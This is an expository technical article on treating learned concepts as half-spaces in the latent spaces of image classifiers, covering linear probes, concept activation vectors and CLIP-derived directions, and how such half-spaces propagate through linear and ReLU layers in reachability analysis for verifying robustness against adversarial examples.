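# Concepts as half-spaces in the latent space of image classifiers, and the reachability analysis they allow

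## Networks, adversarial examples and reachability analysis

A traffic-sign classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a photograph and computes a score for each kind of sign. Its developers know rules about signs that they didn't write into the network, such as that a red, octagonal sign is a stop sign. Suppose they attach two small classifiers that use the network's intermediate results to compute a score for "red" and a score for "octagonal". They can then test the rule by checking whether any small change to a photograph of a stop sign keeps both of these scores above their thresholds while lowering the "stop sign" score below its own.

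Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, raised this question for networks that are already trained. In their proposal, if the extra classifiers are linear, each concept occupies one side of a flat boundary in the space of intermediate results, and one can follow these sides through the network's layers when searching for inputs that break the rule. This technique, reachability analysis, predates their paper and comes from neural network verification, which tries to prove statements about every input in a region rather than test only a sample.

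### A classifier as a chain of layers

A picture enters the network as a list of numbers. A color image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 of them, three per pixel, and together they form the input vector $x$. A feed-forward network sends this vector through a fixed sequence of layers, without loops. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, layer $i$ computes

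$$z_i = \sigma(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad z_0 = x.$$

Training fixes the entries of the matrix $W_i$ and the vector $b_i$, which make up the linear (strictly speaking, affine) part of the layer. Convolutions are linear in this sense too. In a ReLU network, the activation function $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$, applied to each number separately. The last layer usually has no ReLU. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighboring values, can be written with ReLUs because $\max(a, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) + b$.

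An activation pattern specifies, for every ReLU in the network, whether its input is positive or negative. A ReLU passes a positive input on unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one. Within one pattern, the whole network is therefore linear, multiplying its input by a single matrix and adding a single vector. This makes the network easier to analyze, but the work of exact analysis grows with the number of patterns that can occur.

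The vector $z_i$ is the activation vector of layer $i$, and the space of all such vectors is the latent space of that layer. Dankworth and Schwalbe write $f_{i \to j}$ for the part of the network that maps activations at layer $i$ to those at layer $j$, and $f_{\to i}$ for the part from the input image up to layer $i$. A network with $n$ layers is then $f = f_{i \to n} \circ f_{\to i}$ for any intermediate layer $i$. Different concepts can attach to different layers. A concept probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of one layer while the network itself stays frozen, and one probe might detect "red" at layer 1 while another detects "octagonal" at layer 3. Analyzing both concepts together requires relating the two latent spaces, which $f_{1 \to 3}$ does.

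### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from one the network handles correctly, but for which the output is wrong. To make "slightly" precise, one picks a picture $x_0$ and a radius $\varepsilon$ and considers the perturbation ball

$$\{x : \|x - x_0\| \le \varepsilon\},$$

the set of all inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$. Under the maximum norm, a frequent choice, each pixel value may move by at most $\varepsilon$, and the "ball" is really a box with one dimension per pixel value. The box has a practical advantage, since linear inequalities describe it completely.

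Dankworth and Schwalbe state the attacker's problem as a minimization, where the attacker seeks the smallest change $\delta$ for which $f(x_0 + \delta)$ is in a set $Y^-$ of malicious outputs. The two versions agree, because the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains an adversarial example exactly when the smallest successful change is no larger than $\varepsilon$.

What counts as malicious depends on the attack. An untargeted attack on a stop sign succeeds when the network's confidence in "stop sign" drops below the threshold for accepting that class, whatever else the network outputs. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong class, such as a speed limit of 120, and succeeds when the confidence in that class reaches its threshold. Neither criterion involves intermediate concepts. If an attack on a stop sign also removes "red" from the network's intermediate results, the final answer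 is wrong but the rule about red octagons still holds, because its condition is no longer met.

Such attacks work very well on networks without special training. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) ran projected gradient descent against several traffic-sign classifiers in *Attack logics, not outputs*, a follow-up with the same main title. This standard attack uses the network's gradients to change the pixels step by step toward a worse output, while keeping the result inside the ball. For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall and is at best 1) fell from 0.968 on the original pictures to 0.057 on the attacked ones. The radius was 0.3, chosen by trials on handwritten digits. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, every pixel could change by almost a third of the full range, so these figures don't show how well invisible changes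 would work.

### Finding a counterexample and proving there is none

In Liu and colleagues' formulation, the property to check is that $f(x)$ lies in an output set $Y$ whenever $x$ lies in an input set $X$. For robustness, $X$ is the perturbation ball and $Y$ contains the outputs in which the correct class scores highest. A counterexample is an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$.

Falsifying a property means finding one counterexample, while verifying it means proving that none exists among the infinitely many inputs in $X$. An attack can falsify a property but never verify it. For example, a gradient-based attack follows one path through the ball from each starting point, so if it finds no counterexample, one may still lie off those paths.

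The survey uses two standards for methods that claim to verify a property. A method is sound if the property holds whenever the method reports that it does. It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. Many practical methods are sound but incomplete, so their proofs are reliable, but a property they fail to prove may still hold.

One search can sometimes settle the matter either way, as Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, showed. They call a set $O$ of outputs reachable from a set $I$ of inputs if at least one $x$ in $I$ has $f(x)$ in $O$. The search for adversarial examples is a special case, with the perturbation ball as $I$ and the malicious outputs as $O$. When linear inequalities describe both sets, the question becomes a system of linear constraints with one additional yes-or-no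 variable per ReLU. For a ReLU with input $a$, output $y$ and yes-or-no variable $d$, the constraints are

$$y \ge a, \quad y \le a + Md, \quad y \ge 0, \quad y \le M(1-d),$$

where $M$ is a sufficiently large constant. Setting $d = 0$ forces $y = a$, and setting $d = 1$ forces $y = 0$, so the two values of $d$ stand for the two sides of the ReLU. If a solver finds numbers that satisfy the whole system, they contain a counterexample. If no such numbers exist, $O$ is unreachable and the property holds.

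Lomuscio and Maganti tried this on a small network that balances a pole on a moving cart. One check covered states with the cart near the left end of its track and the pole at an angle between −2 and −1.5 degrees. The solver searched for a state where the network's score for a push to the right did not exceed its score for a push to the left by at least 10. It found none, so the margin is at least 10 throughout that region. A further check allowed angles from −2 to 1 degree and higher cart speeds, and the solver returned a solution. Lomuscio and Maganti added small slack terms to the constraints because rounding errors could otherwise make a reachable output look unreachable.

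### Following a region through the layers

Reachability analysis in the geometric sense works with whole regions. In a plane with coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$, a straight line separates two sides. Either side, together with the line, is a half-space, given by $w \cdot x + b \ge 0$, where $w$ is perpendicular to the line and changing $b$ shifts the line. The formula is the same in a latent space with thousands of dimensions. A polytope is a bounded region where finitely many half-spaces overlap, though Liu and colleagues also allow unbounded ones. The square with both coordinates between −1 and 1 is a polytope made from four half-spaces, and it will serve as the set of permitted inputs.

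A layer might compute $u = x_1 + x_2$ and $v = x_1 - x_2$ and then apply a ReLU to each. The linear step turns the square into a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The ReLUs leave the upper right quarter of the diamond in place and move everything else onto the axes or to the origin. The result is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). This triangle is the layer's reachable set, which contains all the values the layer can take when the input ranges over the square.

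Suppose that outputs with $u \ge 1$ are unwanted. A forward analysis checks whether the triangle overlaps this half-space. The two overlap, so a counterexample exists, such as the input (1, 1), which the layer maps to (2, 0). If only outputs with $u \ge 3$ were unwanted, there would be no overlap, which would prove that no counterexample exists.

A backward analysis starts from the unwanted region and computes its preimage, the set of all points that the layer maps into that region. For $u \ge 1$ the preimage is the half-space $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, because a ReLU does not alter values of 1 or more. It overlaps the square in the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and every point of that triangle is a counterexample. The preimage also contains points far outside the square, such as (10, 10), because the backward step does not take the permitted inputs into account. The analysis therefore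 has to restrict the result to those inputs at some stage.

With more layers, either procedure goes one layer at a time. Going forwards, the reachable set of one layer is the input set of the next. Going backwards, the preimage under the last layer is the target for the layer before it. The regions rarely stay as simple as a triangle, and an exact method may have to track a growing collection of polytopes. Many methods avoid this by using an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the true one and possibly more. Interval arithmetic, for instance, records only the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. In the example, it bounds $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 2 after the ReLUs, replacing the triangle with a square. That square contains (2, 2), a spurious latent point, meaning one that no permitted input produces. If the unwanted region is $u + v \ge 3$, the square overlaps it and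 the triangle does not, so the property holds but interval arithmetic cannot prove it. An over-approximation never proves a false property, because if it misses the unwanted region, the true reachable set does too.

A concept half-space gives a reachability analysis a constraint to apply at a hidden layer. An input that breaks the stop-sign rule must produce an activation vector on the "red" side at the layer of the "red" probe, one on the "octagonal" side at the layer of the "octagonal" probe, and an output below the threshold for "stop sign". The analysis can discard anything on the wrong side of any of these boundaries. When Liu and colleagues wrote their survey, they had seen only one method that searched in hidden layers, DLV, which looks for adversarial inputs layer by layer.

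### Where the proposal comes from

Dankworth and Schwalbe, both at the University of Lübeck, presented their paper as a work in progress at OVERLAY, a workshop on artificial intelligence and formal verification held in Bologna on October 26, 2025, as part of the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. According to Montanari, Orlandini and colleagues (2025), in the workshop's proceedings, *Formal Methods for AI*, the organizers accepted 19 papers and 10 works in progress from 34 submissions. With so few submissions rejected, acceptance offers little assurance about the mathematics.

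The authors describe their work as a short position paper. It contains definitions, proof sketches and a list of hoped-for benefits, but no experiments. They were still planning experiments on handwritten digits, German traffic signs and ImageNet. The reachability argument is in a brief appendix. The authors present it mainly as a way to speed up falsification, but a search through regions that ends with an empty one would also count as verification, provided that no step had dropped a point it should have kept.

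The follow-up of October 2026, with Mächtle and Eisenbarth as additional authors, supplied experiments on the digits, the traffic signs and vulnerability detection in program code. For the image networks, Dankworth and colleagues used gradient-based attacks to look for rule-breaking inputs, then retrained the networks on what they found. For the code task, they rewrote programs at random without changing their meaning. These experiments bear on whether concept-based rules make useful targets for attack and retraining, but they do not measure whether following half-spaces through the layers saves any work.

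## How a learned concept becomes a half-space

Training a probe for "red" takes a set of pictures that contain the concept, a set that do not, and a choice of layer $i$. Each picture $x$ gives an activation vector $z = f_{\to i}(x)$, which keeps the picture's label. From the labelled vectors, a training algorithm finds one weight per neuron, collected in the vector $w$, and an offset $b_0$, so that the score

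$$s(z) = w \cdot z + b_0$$

is high for vectors from red pictures and low for the rest.

Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine are common algorithms for learning the concept. They penalize mistakes differently and can find different weights for the same pictures, but both return a weight vector and an offset, which are enough to define a half-space.

### From a probability to an inequality

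Dankworth and Schwalbe let each probe output a number between 0 and 1, so that it can enter a logical formula as a degree of truth. A linear score can take any value, so the probe has to squeeze it into that range, usually with the sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, and one might expect it to bend the boundary of the concept. It does not, because a higher score always gives a higher output. For any threshold $\theta$ strictly between 0 and 1,

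$$\sigma(w \cdot z + b_0) \ge \theta \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad w \cdot z + b_0 \ge \ln\frac{\theta}{1 - \theta}.$$

Moving the logarithm to the left-hand side gives the concept half-space $w \cdot z + b \ge 0$, with $b = b_0 - \ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$. At a threshold of 0.5, the logarithm is zero and $b$ equals $b_0$. Dankworth and Schwalbe write the condition with a strict inequality, which excludes only the boundary.

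For example, a layer with two neurons might have a probe with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b_0 = -1$. The activation vector (2, 1) then has a score of 2 and an output of 0.88, (1, 1) has a score of 0 and an output of 0.5, and (1, 2) has a score of −1 and an output of 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the half-space is $2z_1 - z_2 - 1 \ge 0$, which contains (2, 1), has (1, 1) on its boundary and excludes (1, 2). Raising the threshold to 0.9 gives $2z_1 - z_2 - 3.20 \ge 0$, which excludes all three vectors, and lowering it to 0.2 gives $2z_1 - z_2 + 0.39 \ge 0$, which contains all three.

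The three boundaries are parallel, so the half-spaces are nested. A proof that no input in the perturbation ball breaks the stop-sign rule with the "red" threshold at 0.5 therefore also holds at 0.9, as long as the other thresholds stay the same.

### Concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used such probes to measure how much a concept influences a class, for example how much stripes matter for "zebra". They trained a linear classifier to tell the activations of striped objects from those of random photographs, and called the vector perpendicular to its boundary a concept activation vector (CAV). Their test, TCAV, computes the share of zebra pictures for which the network's "zebra" score rises when the picture's activations move slightly along the CAV.

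TCAV uses only the direction of $w$, so the offset, which sets the threshold for "striped", does not affect the result. A rule about concepts needs both the direction and the offset, so a CAV alone does not define a half-space.

The meaning of the half-space also depends on which pictures serve as examples without the concept. To draw finer distinctions, Kim and colleagues replaced the random photographs with examples of related concepts, such as dotted and meshed textures. The resulting half-space contains activations more like stripes than like dots or meshes, which is a different condition from having stripes at all.

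Training returns a vector even for randomly chosen "concept" pictures. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random photographs. They kept a concept only if its TCAV scores differed consistently from 0.5, the value they expected for an unrelated concept. In one layer this removed a "dotted" vector that had seemed important for zebras. The check tests whether a concept influences a class and does not establish that the boundary is in the right place.

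### Probes on convolutional layers

A convolutional layer outputs a grid of locations, each with the same set of channels. A channel holds the outputs of one learned filter across the grid. In VGG16, a widely used image network, the last such layer has 14 by 14 locations and 512 channels, or 100,352 numbers. Kim and colleagues flatten this grid into one long vector. The probe has a separate weight for every channel at every location and defines an ordinary half-space in the space of whole activation maps. The drawback is that the training pictures have to cover both "red" at the upper left and "red" at the lower right, because these involve different weights.

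Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used one weight per channel instead. They worked mainly with AlexNet, an early image network, and with a collection of over 60,000 pictures annotated for 1,197 concepts, from colors and textures to objects and scenes. To decide whether a picture contains a concept anywhere, they averaged each channel over the grid and applied a linear score and a sigmoid. If $z_p$ is the vector of channel values at location $p$ and there are $P$ locations, this score is

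$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{P}\sum_p z_p\right) + b_0 = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \left(w \cdot z_p + b_0\right).$$

The left side is linear in the whole activation map, so a threshold on it gives a half-space in the space of activation maps too. The right side is the average of the scores at all locations, so it can miss small objects. On a grid of four locations with scores of 5, −3, −3 and −3, the average is −1, and the concept counts as absent although one location clearly has it.

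Applying the probe at each location separately avoids this averaging but makes the region more complicated. "Red at location $p$" is a half-space in the space of whole maps. "Red nowhere" is still described by linear inequalities, one for each of the 196 locations in the VGG16 grid. "Red somewhere" is a union of 196 half-spaces, which is generally not convex. A counterexample to the stop-sign rule must be red somewhere, so a solver would have to check the locations one at a time or add yes-or-no variables like those for ReLUs.

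Fong and Vedaldi trained probes for single locations, to mark where in a picture a concept appears, but these probes do not define half-spaces in the raw activations. Their method first replaces each channel value with 1 if it exceeds a cutoff and with 0 otherwise, then applies the weights to these ones and zeros. The cutoff is high enough that only 0.5 percent of values pass it. If there are two channels, both with weight 1, the concept counts as present wherever either channel exceeds its cutoff. This region is L-shaped, so no single straight line bounds it. Obtaining a half-space would require training the probe on the original values.

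### Concept directions from text

Labelling pictures for every concept takes work, which Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues avoid in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) by using CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and one for text. Both output vectors in the same space, and training aligns each picture's vector with its caption's vector. To get a direction for "metallic", Mangal and colleagues average the text vectors of several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object".

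This direction is in CLIP's space, while the network under study has a latent space of its own. An affine map connects the two. It sends an activation vector $z$ of the classifier to

$$u = Mz + d,$$

where a least-squares fit over a set of pictures chooses the matrix $M$ and the vector $d$ so that $u$ comes close to CLIP's own vector for the same picture. The fit needs pictures but no concept labels. It is only approximate: for the ResNet18 classifier that Mangal and colleagues tested, the map accounted for about 79 percent of the variance on test pictures.

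CLIP measures how well a picture matches a text by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For a concept with text vector $q$,

$$\cos(u, q) = \frac{u \cdot q}{\|u\| \, \|q\|}.$$

This expression is not linear in $u$, because $u$ also appears in the denominator. Mangal and colleagues get around that by comparing two concepts. "More metallic than hairy" means that $\cos(u, q_{\text{metallic}})$ is larger than $\cos(u, q_{\text{hairy}})$. Both cosines contain the factor $1/\|u\|$, which is positive, so it cancels:

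$$u \cdot r > 0, \qquad r = \frac{q_{\text{metallic}}}{\|q_{\text{metallic}}\|} - \frac{q_{\text{hairy}}}{\|q_{\text{hairy}}\|}.$$

In CLIP's space this is a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. Substituting $u = Mz + d$ gives the condition in the classifier's own layer,

$$(M^\top r) \cdot z + r \cdot d > 0.$$

It has the same form as a trained probe, with $w = M^\top r$ and $b = r \cdot d$. The boundary generally doesn't pass through the origin here, because the affine map adds the offset $r \cdot d$.

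A fixed cutoff on one cosine would not work as well. The condition $\cos(u, q) \ge \tau$ is the same as $u \cdot q \ge \tau \|u\| \|q\|$, where $\|u\|$ does not cancel. For $\tau = 0.5$, it describes a cone of all directions within 60 degrees of $q$. For $\tau = -0.5$, it describes everything outside a cone of the same width around $-q$, which is not convex. Only $\tau = 0$ gives a half-space. In more than two dimensions the cones are round, so finitely many linear inequalities can't describe them exactly, and a solver for linear constraints would need an approximation.

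Ranking one concept above another doesn't establish that a picture has either concept. A picture of a lawn may count as more metallic than hairy, or the reverse, without being either. To say that a picture "has" a concept, Mangal and colleagues require that concept to rank above every concept on a list, which in practice they restrict to concepts irrelevant to the picture. Each comparison adds one half-space, and the overlap of these half-spaces is a convex region with flat sides. Adding concepts to the list can shrink this region but never enlarge it.

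Dankworth and Schwalbe chose trained probes over this method partly because text can be imprecise when words are close in meaning but describe things that differ in small visual details, such as "circle" and "octagon". That imprecision is a serious weakness for the stop-sign rule. Trained probes avoid it but need a labelled set of pictures for every concept.

### Other ways to represent a concept

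The simplest alternative ties a concept to a single neuron or channel and counts the concept as present when $z_k \ge T$. This is also a half-space, whose normal points along one coordinate axis. Fong and Vedaldi tested whether that restriction matters by comparing the best single channel with a learned combination of all channels. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well for 88.1 percent of concepts at detecting whether a picture contained the concept, and for 75.7 percent at locating it. Many of the exceptions seem to come from a shortage of data. Of the 133 concepts for which the combination did worse on the first task, 103 appeared in at most 20 training pictures.

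A combination doesn't need to use every channel. For most categories, about 50 channels were enough to reach the best accuracy in deciding whether a concept was present, and scenes needed only about 15. A single channel can also match several concepts. About 15 percent of the channels in AlexNet's first layer were the best match for at least 20 concepts on the marking task. Some sharing was unavoidable because there were more than ten concepts for every channel in that layer, but the sharing shows why a threshold on one channel can easily pick up other concepts.

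A concept direction, such as a CAV, is a vector without a threshold. Concept boundary vectors, introduced in 2024, are also concept directions, derived from the boundary between the activations of different concepts. A direction can rank pictures from less to more red, but it needs an offset to define a region.

Concept Activation Regions, which Crabbé and van der Schaar introduced in 2022, replace the flat boundary with a curved one. The region can then fit concept examples that lie in several clusters or surround the examples without the concept. A single linear inequality no longer describes the region, so reachability analysis has to approximate it or use a solver that handles curved constraints. Dankworth and Schwalbe prefer linear probes as a compromise, because these combine many neurons, unlike a single-neuron threshold, and still keep the region simple.

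A concept can also be represented by several linear vectors instead of one. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, fit local vectors to individual pictures and compare them with methods that use one global vector per concept. Using several vectors makes sense if a concept looks very different from one picture to the next. If each local vector had its own offset, and meeting any one of the resulting thresholds counted as having the concept, the region would be a union of half-spaces. The analysis would then need separate cases, as it does for "red somewhere" in a convolutional layer.

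### The best separator and the direction of the concept

The normal $w$ is the direction in which the probe's score rises fastest. It can differ greatly from the direction in which activations move when a picture becomes redder. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained why for recordings of brain activity, and their argument applies to any linear classifier.

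In their example, two measurements $x_1$ and $x_2$ come from two conditions. The average is (1.5, 0) in one condition and (−1.5, 0) in the other, so the conditions differ only along the first axis. Within each condition, the measurements scatter with the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best linear separator is nevertheless proportional to (1, 2), about 63 degrees away from the direction in which the conditions differ. It gives the second measurement twice the weight of the first because their covariance is negative. When noise pushes $x_1$ up, it tends to push $x_2$ down, so adding $2x_2$ to $x_1$ cancels part of the noise. This leaves the difference between the two conditions' averages at 3 but reduces the variance within a condition from 1.02 to 0.42, which raises the correlation with the correct label from 0.83 to 0.92.

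Haufe and colleagues call $w$ a filter and the direction in which the signal appears in the data a pattern. For a single filter, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_z w}{\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot z)},$$

where $\Sigma_z$ is the covariance matrix of all the data, both conditions together. In the example, with equally many measurements from each condition, this formula turns (1, 2) back into a multiple of (1, 0). It also implies $w \cdot a = 1$. Moving along the pattern therefore always raises the probe's score, even when the filter points mostly elsewhere.

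Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested the difference in image networks. To measure a concept's true direction, they made pairs of pictures with and without the concept by inserting time stamps into photographs of skin lesions, brightening X-rays of hands, and changing the parts of computer-generated birds. The change in activations within each pair gave the true direction. They compared it with the normal of a support vector machine and with a pattern, which for yes-or-no labels is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the pattern was closer to the true direction, but the support vector machine separated the pictures better.

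Changing the scale of one neuron is enough to make the direction in which the concept moves the activations differ from the weight vector that logistic regression learns. If the neuron's activations were ten times as large, the concept would move that neuron ten times as far, but logistic regression without a penalty on large weights would give it a tenth of the weight, because the product of weight and activation has to stay the same.

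The separator is the better choice for a concept half-space, because the region should contain the activations of pictures that have the concept and exclude the others. Pahde and colleagues also recommend filters for deciding whether a concept is present. But a large weight in $w$ does not mean that a neuron carries the concept, and adding a multiple of $w$ to an activation vector need not give the vector of a redder picture. The filters were also sensitive to the random seed and to the strength of the penalty on large weights, especially with little data, so two probes for the same concept can produce different half-spaces.

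### How well a flat boundary fits

Perfect separation of the training pictures is weak evidence for a flat boundary. In a space with $m$ dimensions, a hyperplane can split $m + 1$ points into two groups in every possible way, unless the points all lie on one hyperplane. A probe on the flattened VGG16 layer could therefore separate 30 pictures even if their labels were random. The relevant measure is the probe's accuracy on pictures it was not trained on.

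On such held-out pictures, Kim and colleagues found that probes for simple concepts, such as colors, were accurate throughout the network, while probes for more abstract concepts, such as objects, became more accurate toward the output. Fong and Vedaldi's results in AlexNet also generally improved with depth, except for colors. They found large differences between categories of concept, which suggests that some kinds fit a linear combination of channels less well than others. They named the restriction to linear combinations as a limitation of their method.

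These results support attaching "red" to an early layer and "octagonal" to a later one, as in Dankworth and Schwalbe's illustration. Dankworth and Schwalbe also object to methods tied to one late layer because simple visual concepts may fade there. The results give less support to this concern, since colors remained easy to detect in the later layers that Kim and colleagues probed. This may not hold for every network, so it is worth measuring before choosing a layer.

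Pahde and colleagues measured separation with the area under the curve, or AUC, the probability that a random picture with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. A high AUC means that $w$ ranks the pictures well, but the AUC doesn't depend on the offset, so a probe with an excellent AUC can still have its boundary in the wrong place. For a concept half-space, the error rates at the chosen offset matter more than the AUC.

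Most of these layer-by-layer results come from older convolutional networks such as AlexNet and VGG16, so they are a poor guide to newer designs such as vision transformers. The training method may also matter. Fong and Vedaldi examined versions of AlexNet trained without class labels, on tasks such as tracking objects in video. Combining channels in these versions improved results five- to sixfold over the best single channel, compared with two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels. Concepts were spread over more channels in the versions trained without labels, but a linear probe could still combine those channels.

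## What linear layers and ReLUs do to a half-space

Combining a "red" probe at one layer with an "octagonal" probe at another requires carrying at least one of the two half-spaces to a different layer. Between neighboring layers, a linear step turns the activation vector $z$ into $u = Wz + b$, and a ReLU step then turns $u$ into $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(u)$. The preimages of a concept's two sides at the earlier layer stay disjoint, but their boundary can be bent. If the two sides are carried forward instead, their reachable sets can overlap, and an activation in the overlap doesn't determine whether the concept was present at the earlier layer.

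The formulas are easier to read with the probe's offset on the right-hand side. A half-space then has the form $n \cdot z \ge c$, where $n$ is the probe's weight vector and $c$ is a cutoff. The letter $b$ stands for the layer's offset.

### Linear layers, backwards

If the half-space is $n \cdot u \ge c$, substituting $u = Wz + b$ gives the matching condition on the previous layer's activations:

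$$(W^\top n) \cdot z \ge c - n \cdot b.$$

This preimage is exact. It is again a half-space, with normal $W^\top n$, unless $W^\top n = 0$. In that case the left-hand side is zero for every $z$, so the preimage is the whole space if $c \le n \cdot b$ and empty otherwise. For example, if two neurons have the same weights, the difference between their values is the same for every $z$, so a half-space that depends only on this difference has a preimage that is either the whole space or empty. This case does not arise for a useful probe trained on $u$, because a probe with $W^\top n = 0$ would give every picture the same score.

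*The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) applies the same substitution to a polyhedron, a possibly unbounded region defined by several linear inequalities. Each inequality becomes one new inequality, so their number does not grow, although some may become redundant or contradict each other. In one of the paper's examples, the layer computes $u = -0.46z_1 + 0.32z_2 + 2$, and the target is the interval from 2 to 3. The preimage is the strip $0 \le -0.46z_1 + 0.32z_2 \le 1$, which is infinitely long because moving $z$ along it does not change $u$.

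### Linear layers, forwards

Finding which vectors $u$ the layer can produce from a half-space $n \cdot z \ge c$ is harder when $z$ can change without changing $u$. The answer depends on the row space of $W$, which is the set of all weighted sums of its rows.

If $n$ lies in the row space, there is a vector $m$ with $n = W^\top m$. Then $n \cdot z = m \cdot Wz = m \cdot (u - b)$, so the probe's score can be computed from $u$ alone. The reachable set consists of all vectors in the layer's range that satisfy

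$$m \cdot u \ge c + m \cdot b,$$

where the range is the set of all vectors $Wz + b$. The half-space remains a half-space of the range.

If $n$ does not lie in the row space, there is a direction $v$ with $Wv = 0$ and $n \cdot v > 0$. Adding a large enough multiple of $v$ to any $z$ moves it into the half-space, and subtracting a large enough multiple moves it out, but neither changes $u$. Every vector in the range can therefore be reached from both inside and outside the half-space, so the half-space does not constrain $u$ within that range. *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (Vallin, Larsson and Larson, 2023) describes the same effect for layers with fewer outputs than inputs, where the output does not depend on the part of $z$ perpendicular to the rows of $W$.

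The simplest case is a layer that keeps only the first of two coordinates, so that $W = (1, 0)$ and $u = z_1$. The half-space $z_1 \ge 1$ becomes $u \ge 1$. The half-space $z_1 + z_2 \ge 1$ puts no constraint on $u$, because any value of $z_1$ satisfies the inequality when $z_2$ is large enough.

A layer with at least as many outputs as inputs usually has a row space that fills the latent space, so its linear step maps every half-space to a half-space within the step's range. A layer with 512 inputs and 10 outputs has a row space of at most 10 dimensions, which will almost never contain the normal of a separately trained probe, so the linear step will almost always map the probe's half-space onto the step's entire range.

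In average pooling over the whole grid of a convolutional layer, each row of the pooling matrix has equal weights at all locations of one channel and zeros elsewhere. Fong and Vedaldi's probe for whole pictures has one weight per channel, so it lies in the row space and pooling preserves its half-space. Pooling generally does not preserve the half-spaces of Kim and colleagues' probes, which have a separate weight for every location.

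Bounds on $z$ can save part of the constraint. If $z$ lies in the box with $0 \le z_1 \le 2$ and $0 \le z_2 \le 0.5$, then $z_1 + z_2 \ge 1$ still implies $z_1 \ge 0.5$. In general, one can choose any vector $m$ and split the normal into $n = W^\top m + v$, where $v$ is the remainder. For all $z$ in a bounded set $Z$ that also satisfy $n \cdot z \ge c$,

$$m \cdot (u - b) \ge c - \max_{z \in Z} v \cdot z.$$

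The maximum is the most that the part the layer ignores could contribute to the score. In the example it is 0.5. If $z_2$ could be as large as 3, the result would be $z_1 \ge -2$, which the bounds already imply. A small perturbation ball usually gives tighter bounds on $z$ than a large one, and therefore preserves more of the constraint.

A solver can also avoid the loss by keeping $z$ among its variables and imposing $n \cdot z \ge c$ directly. Lomuscio and Maganti's system of constraints keeps such variables for every layer. The solver then has more variables to handle than an analysis that keeps only the reachable set of the latest layer.

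### ReLUs, forwards

To find the reachable set of the half-space $n \cdot u \ge c$ under a ReLU step, we can fix an output $y$ and find the inputs $u$ that produce it. Where $y_i$ is positive, $u_i$ must equal $y_i$. Where $y_i$ is zero, $u_i$ can be zero or any negative number. The output $y$ is reachable if at least one of these inputs lies in the half-space, so we only need to check the one with the highest score $n \cdot u$.

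If some coordinate with $y_i = 0$ has a negative weight $n_i$, then lowering $u_i$ raises the score without limit, and $y$ is always reachable. If there is no such coordinate, the best choice is $u_i = 0$ wherever $y_i = 0$. This means $u = y$, so $y$ is reachable exactly when $n \cdot y \ge c$. The reachable set is therefore

$$\{y \ge 0 : n \cdot y \ge c\} \;\cup\; \{y \ge 0 : y_i = 0 \text{ for some } i \text{ with } n_i < 0\}.$$

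For the half-space $u_1 - u_2 \ge 1$, the first part is the wedge of non-negative points with $y_1 - y_2 \ge 1$. The second part is the entire non-negative horizontal axis, because the weight of $u_2$ is negative. Their union is the wedge plus the line segment from (1, 0) to the origin.

*Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yang, Yamaguchi et al., 2021) computes the reachable set of a polytope exactly, one neuron at a time. A linear layer only moves the polytope's corners. For a ReLU, the algorithm cuts the polytope along the hyperplane where the neuron's input is zero, leaves the positive part unchanged, and sets the neuron's coordinate to zero throughout the negative part.

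The algorithm starts from the points that satisfy $u_1 - u_2 \ge 1$ and have both coordinates between −3 and 3. These points form a triangle with corners (−2, −3), (3, −3) and (3, 2). The first ReLU flattens the part with negative $u_1$ onto the vertical axis. The second flattens everything with negative $u_2$ onto the horizontal axis. The result is the triangle with corners (1, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 2), together with the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0).

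This set is not convex, because it contains (0, 0) and (2, 1) but not their midpoint (1, 0.5). A single ReLU step can thus turn a polytope into a set that is not a polytope, although Dankworth and Schwalbe state in their appendix that forward propagation always produces connected polytopes. The sets do stay connected, because a continuous map keeps a connected set connected. An analysis has to store the result as several polytopes or replace it with a larger convex set.

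The spike also shows that ReLUs can send points from both sides of a concept to the same output. If "present" means $u_1 - u_2 \ge 1$, then (0, −5) is on the "present" side and (−3, −3) is on the "absent" side, but the ReLUs send both to (0, 0). The reachable sets of the two sides overlap at all points $(t, 0)$ with $0 \le t < 1$. For an output in this overlap, no later computation can determine which side the input came from.

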